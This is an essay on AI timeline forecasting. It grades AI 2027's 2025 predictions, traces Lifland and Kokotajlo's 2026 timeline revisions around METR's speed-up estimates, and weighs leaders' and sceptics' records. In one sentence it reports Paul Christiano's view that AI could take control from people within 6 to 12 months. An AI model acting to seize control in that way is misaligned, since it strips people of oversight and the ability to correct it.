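*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the figures in the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It gives each comparison as a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so on this measure the pace was roughly a third of the prediction.

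| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Curve from the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon result depends on which curve is used for comparison. The originally published graph contained an error, and compared with that graph the pace was only 0.66.

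*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A footnote explains that averaging by category was preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

By July a preliminary update had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it between 70% and 90%. Some of this rise may come from a change of method, because the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, from the August grading.

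A single multiplier also hides large differences. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. This measure matters most for the rest of the scenario, because the rapid advance of 2027 depends on AI doing the research. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI makes researchers faster.

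Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though some were easy. One passage, on how companies write rules for their models, was already true when the scenario came out. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario, and public attention to AI had grown much less than predicted, according to the survey Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to measure it.

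Dividing the scenario's timeline by the multiplier gives a date. The scenario reaches automated programming about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. By the same arithmetic, Kokotajlo's median year of 2028 corresponds to a pace of between 48% and 64%, so progress at 65% was slightly faster than his median forecast.

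This method assumes that events will follow the scenario's course at a constant fraction of its speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. Without an adjustment for this, the method placed the period from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, allowing for the slowdown moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

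### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors' own dates moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The milestones in the table are similar but not identical. Kokotajlo's 2025 date is for the start of very rapid AI-driven progress. Lifland's is for a "superhuman coder", which has to do all of a leading company's programming 30 times faster than its best engineer. The 2026 dates are for an "automated coder", which such a company would rather keep than its human programmers.

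The early dates depended heavily on a threshold that nobody could measure. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended METR's trend to the time horizon at which AI could replace programmers. Lifland put that horizon at ten years on METR's kind of task, and Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The 80-fold difference is 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at their assumed doubling time of 4.5 months. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model in response to criticism, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029.

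In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his horizon threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, as he now assumes, the lower threshold alone brings his date forward by about six months, a third of his total change. The rest came from new measurements and a new reading of the trend.

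By August the group had found a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how many times faster AI makes a programmer. They subtract 1, so that a programmer without help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 when AI could replace programmers. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

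But the present speed-up is hard to measure. METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, in an experiment whose participants probably gained less than most programmers would. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by a year, to May 2029. His final median was earlier than May 2028 because the full model allows AI to speed up its own development.

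Methods based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But its members had chosen the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their ranges also differed widely, with Kokotajlo's 90th percentile at April 2030 and Lifland's at October 2070.

A complicated model can depend on one or two inputs of this kind. In the comments below the February grading, a reader quoted Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by Cotra, which estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need. Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing well, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold one.

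### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again on 10 November 2026. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as happening when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

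The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's contribution had been the scenario's weakest point. Under the most aggressive version of the group's model, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance, so something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or the estimate was too high.

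The group mainly investigated how its model could have been wrong, and made new forecasts by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

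These methods are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on information from one company. The earliest date is also the most fragile, because it comes only from the runs that had predicted the speed-up. Fewer than one in 25 runs did so, and they needed unusual assumptions. When the group also required those runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

Research judgement is the hardest of these quantities to measure. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgement. But P-Zero's tasks had checkable outcomes, whereas on the research proposals in TASTE the best model was barely better than guessing.

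METR's estimate is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two reasons to doubt AI's share of the speed-up. First, some of the speed-up could come from extra computing power, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it for experiments. If they had twice what its usual trend would give, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with everything else unchanged. Second, Tadepalli finds the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report implausible, because if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing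 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so AI's total contribution must be higher, but it is hard to see how it could reach 7.

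He also objects to the group's broader forecast, a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. METR studied only AI research. Many people who expect slower progress think AI would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

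Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although in June 2025 he had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad wager by expecting slower progress, thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Not everyone went as far:

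| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (November) | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz (November) | Somewhat under 50% for the same |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research (earlier in 2026) | Just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15% |
| Cotra (March) | 10% for full automation of AI research during 2026 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, though they hope someone will. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. A year without a superhuman AI researcher would not refute the forecast if companies had paused, but if they had delayed their models by only a few weeks, as Anthropic has, such a year would count against it almost as much as it would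 with no delay.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders have made bolder predictions, often without saying how to score them. jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, has scored several. The table also shows where later predictions stood in December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI is probably smarter than any single human (Elon Musk, 2024) | 2025 | Mostly false |
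| AI is smarter than any human at anything (Musk, 2025) | End of 2026 | Not by early December |
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, March 2025) | September 2025 | False for code in general |
| AI makes very small discoveries (OpenAI, 2025) | 2026 | Much too cautious |
| AI can work alone for a full eight-hour day (Julian Schrittwieser, 2025) | Mid-2026 | True for software at 50% reliability |
| No system solves more than 4 of a list of hard tasks (Gary Marcus, 2025) | End of 2025 | Correct |
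| AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields (Anthropic, March 2025) | Early 2027 | Open |

OpenAI's forecast shows that companies don't always exaggerate. It expected more significant discoveries only in 2028 and beyond, but its own model settled Erdős's question about unit distances in May 2026. Optimists can also be right about an achievement and miss the date by only a year. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave 60% odds that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. AI solved one nine months after his deadline, so his forecast was much closer than those of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

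Whether Amodei's forecast about code was right depends on how its wording is read. He seemed to mean all code, and in that sense he was wrong, but he later replied that the figure was true within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that in 2025 AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff kept, yet they reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

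Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, was predicting failure on tasks he had chosen with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata thought that in 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task but not four tasks in total. One reader disagreed about another task, and thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write 10,000 lines of code without errors. Even if AI could do both, it would have stayed within Marcus's limit. His success is modest, because it is much easier to be right that AI won't do several hard things within a year than to predict when it will.

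Sceptical predictions have failed too. In 2023 jessicata expected that language models would still fail in 2025 at a simple word puzzle, or at something similar that people find easy. She now says she was wrong, which she attributes mainly to reasoning models.

Most of the predictions about 2025 in jessicata's collection were too optimistic, whereas most of the forecasts of test scores in the previous section were too pessimistic. As she notes, people who volunteer a prediction about next year are more likely to expect something impressive. Survey respondents, by contrast, include many people who have no dramatic prediction to make.

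### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Of these predictions, Anthropic's is the closest to the forecast that AI will soon solve any problem that top humans can solve. Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei describes such a system as able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and work alone on a task for days or weeks. One of jessicata's readers pointed out that this description does not extend to Nobel-level discoveries, which take years.

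Greenblatt proposed a test of the prediction in late 2025. He would count it as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, do the remote part of research in most scientific fields, or do most office jobs that people can do remotely. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

He also compressed the timetable of *AI 2027* to work out what should happen beforehand if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, AI should complete most engineering tasks that take people at an AI company many months, and research engineers should be working about five times faster. By December, AI should do virtually all research engineering.

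AI is far behind this timetable when measured by the length of tasks it can complete. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's horizon to estimate performance on a company's internal tasks, which turns METR's 40 hours in November into 20, far short of the timetable's many months. But progress was faster than he expected, since the trend he relied on implied a METR horizon of about 16 hours at the end of the year. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12-fold in October, which would put the company well ahead of the timetable if their numbers are right, but Tadepalli finds them implausible.

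AI has met the part of the prediction about theorems, as worded. The rest is unlikely to come true by early 2027, because METR judged in autumn that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. Stronger unreleased models make this somewhat uncertain.

### Driverless cars and radiology

People who doubt current forecasts often point to two older ones. Many executives and engineers predicted that fully driverless cars would be widespread long before now. General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, has since closed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, there was still no sign that AI was about to replace radiologists.

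Both predictions made claims about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. Waymo's cars carry passengers without anyone at the wheel, and the company has published data showing that they crash less often than human drivers. But Waymo limits where they can go, and staff at remote centres can help them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that the problem was nowhere near solved. The cars have only part of the predicted ability, so delays in deployment only partly explain their slow spread.

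A radiologist's job, too, includes more than the task Hinton had in mind. A system that reads scans better than a radiologist still doesn't perform procedures, discuss an unclear case with a surgeon or take legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

Revenue is a clear exception to the apparent pattern that forecasts of ability are too slow and forecasts of deployment too fast. Cotra reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. *AI 2027* also slightly underestimated revenue, even though it overestimated most other things.

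It is more useful to distinguish selling help with part of a job from replacing the whole job. A company can pay for a programming assistant as soon as it saves an engineer some time. Replacing a driver or radiologist has to wait until the system can handle the rarest and hardest parts of the work, and until regulators and customers accept it. Forecasters who imagine replacement tend to be too early. In another example from jessicata's collection, an anonymous commentator predicted in 2025 that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

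Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving separate dates for AI's ability and its adoption. One forecast in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs. AI's spread into half of those jobs is a separate event in the forecast and could take most of another decade. Slow adoption would then not be evidence that AI lacked the ability.

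### Are forecasts still too slow?

Most forecasts of test results were too low, which suggests that current forecasts may be too low as well. The strength of this evidence depends on how many separate mistakes the record contains.

Suppose a forecaster gave median dates for five milestones and AI reached all five early. Each milestone has a 50% chance of arriving before its median date if the forecaster is well calibrated, and we can assume an 80% chance if the forecaster's dates are systematically too late. If the milestones are independent, the chance of five early arrivals is 0.5^5, or 3.1%, in the first case and 0.8^5, or 32.8%, in the second. The record is therefore about 10 times as likely if the forecaster's dates are systematically too late as it is if the forecaster is well calibrated.

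If a single advance, such as the training of reasoning models, moved all five milestones together, they would all be early or all late, and the five results would contain no more information than one. The record would then favour "systematically slow" by only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would end up 91% sure in the first case and 62% sure in the second.

| Separate causes behind the five results | Odds for "systematically slow" | Probability, starting from even odds |
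|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |

The record of AI forecasts is probably closer to the top of this table than the bottom, because a few advances in language models raised most of the test scores together.

A good forecaster can also seem to have predicted progress too late if the record is checked early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030. About five will arrive early and five late. If two have arrived by 2026, the record shows two early arrivals out of two, because none of the others can be counted as late until 2030. A fairer method would compare the number of arrivals with the number the forecaster expected by 2026. If the forecaster gave each milestone a 20% chance of arriving by then, the expected number is two, which matches the result. This bias can't explain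 errors of several decades, as with the Millennium Problem, but it matters for milestones that arrive a year or two ahead of schedule.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming about two years earlier, and his group's November forecast already includes METR's evidence of acceleration. Moving that forecast earlier still because past forecasts were too late would correct for the same error twice. The group also hasn't consistently underestimated the pace of progress. Its 2025 scenario was too fast on most measures, while its August 2026 model gave a very low probability to the speed-up that METR reported in November.

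Cotra faced this question when AI reached her 2026 milestones sooner than she had predicted. In January she had also forecast much larger changes, such as when dismissing all the humans would slow an AI company by 25% or less. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she chose not to raise her probabilities for these larger changes automatically. One reason was that the smaller milestones were easy to specify, and so easier for AI. Another was that people whose judgement she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI.

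Cotra's reasoning applies to sceptics as well. The delay in driverless cars is weak evidence about when AI will automate AI research, because a research program can fail many times without hurting anyone. The best guide to work that needs judgement and long-term planning is the record on similar work, which is short. Her forecasts for logistics and video were roughly on schedule in August, which gives little reason to move forecasts for such work earlier or later.
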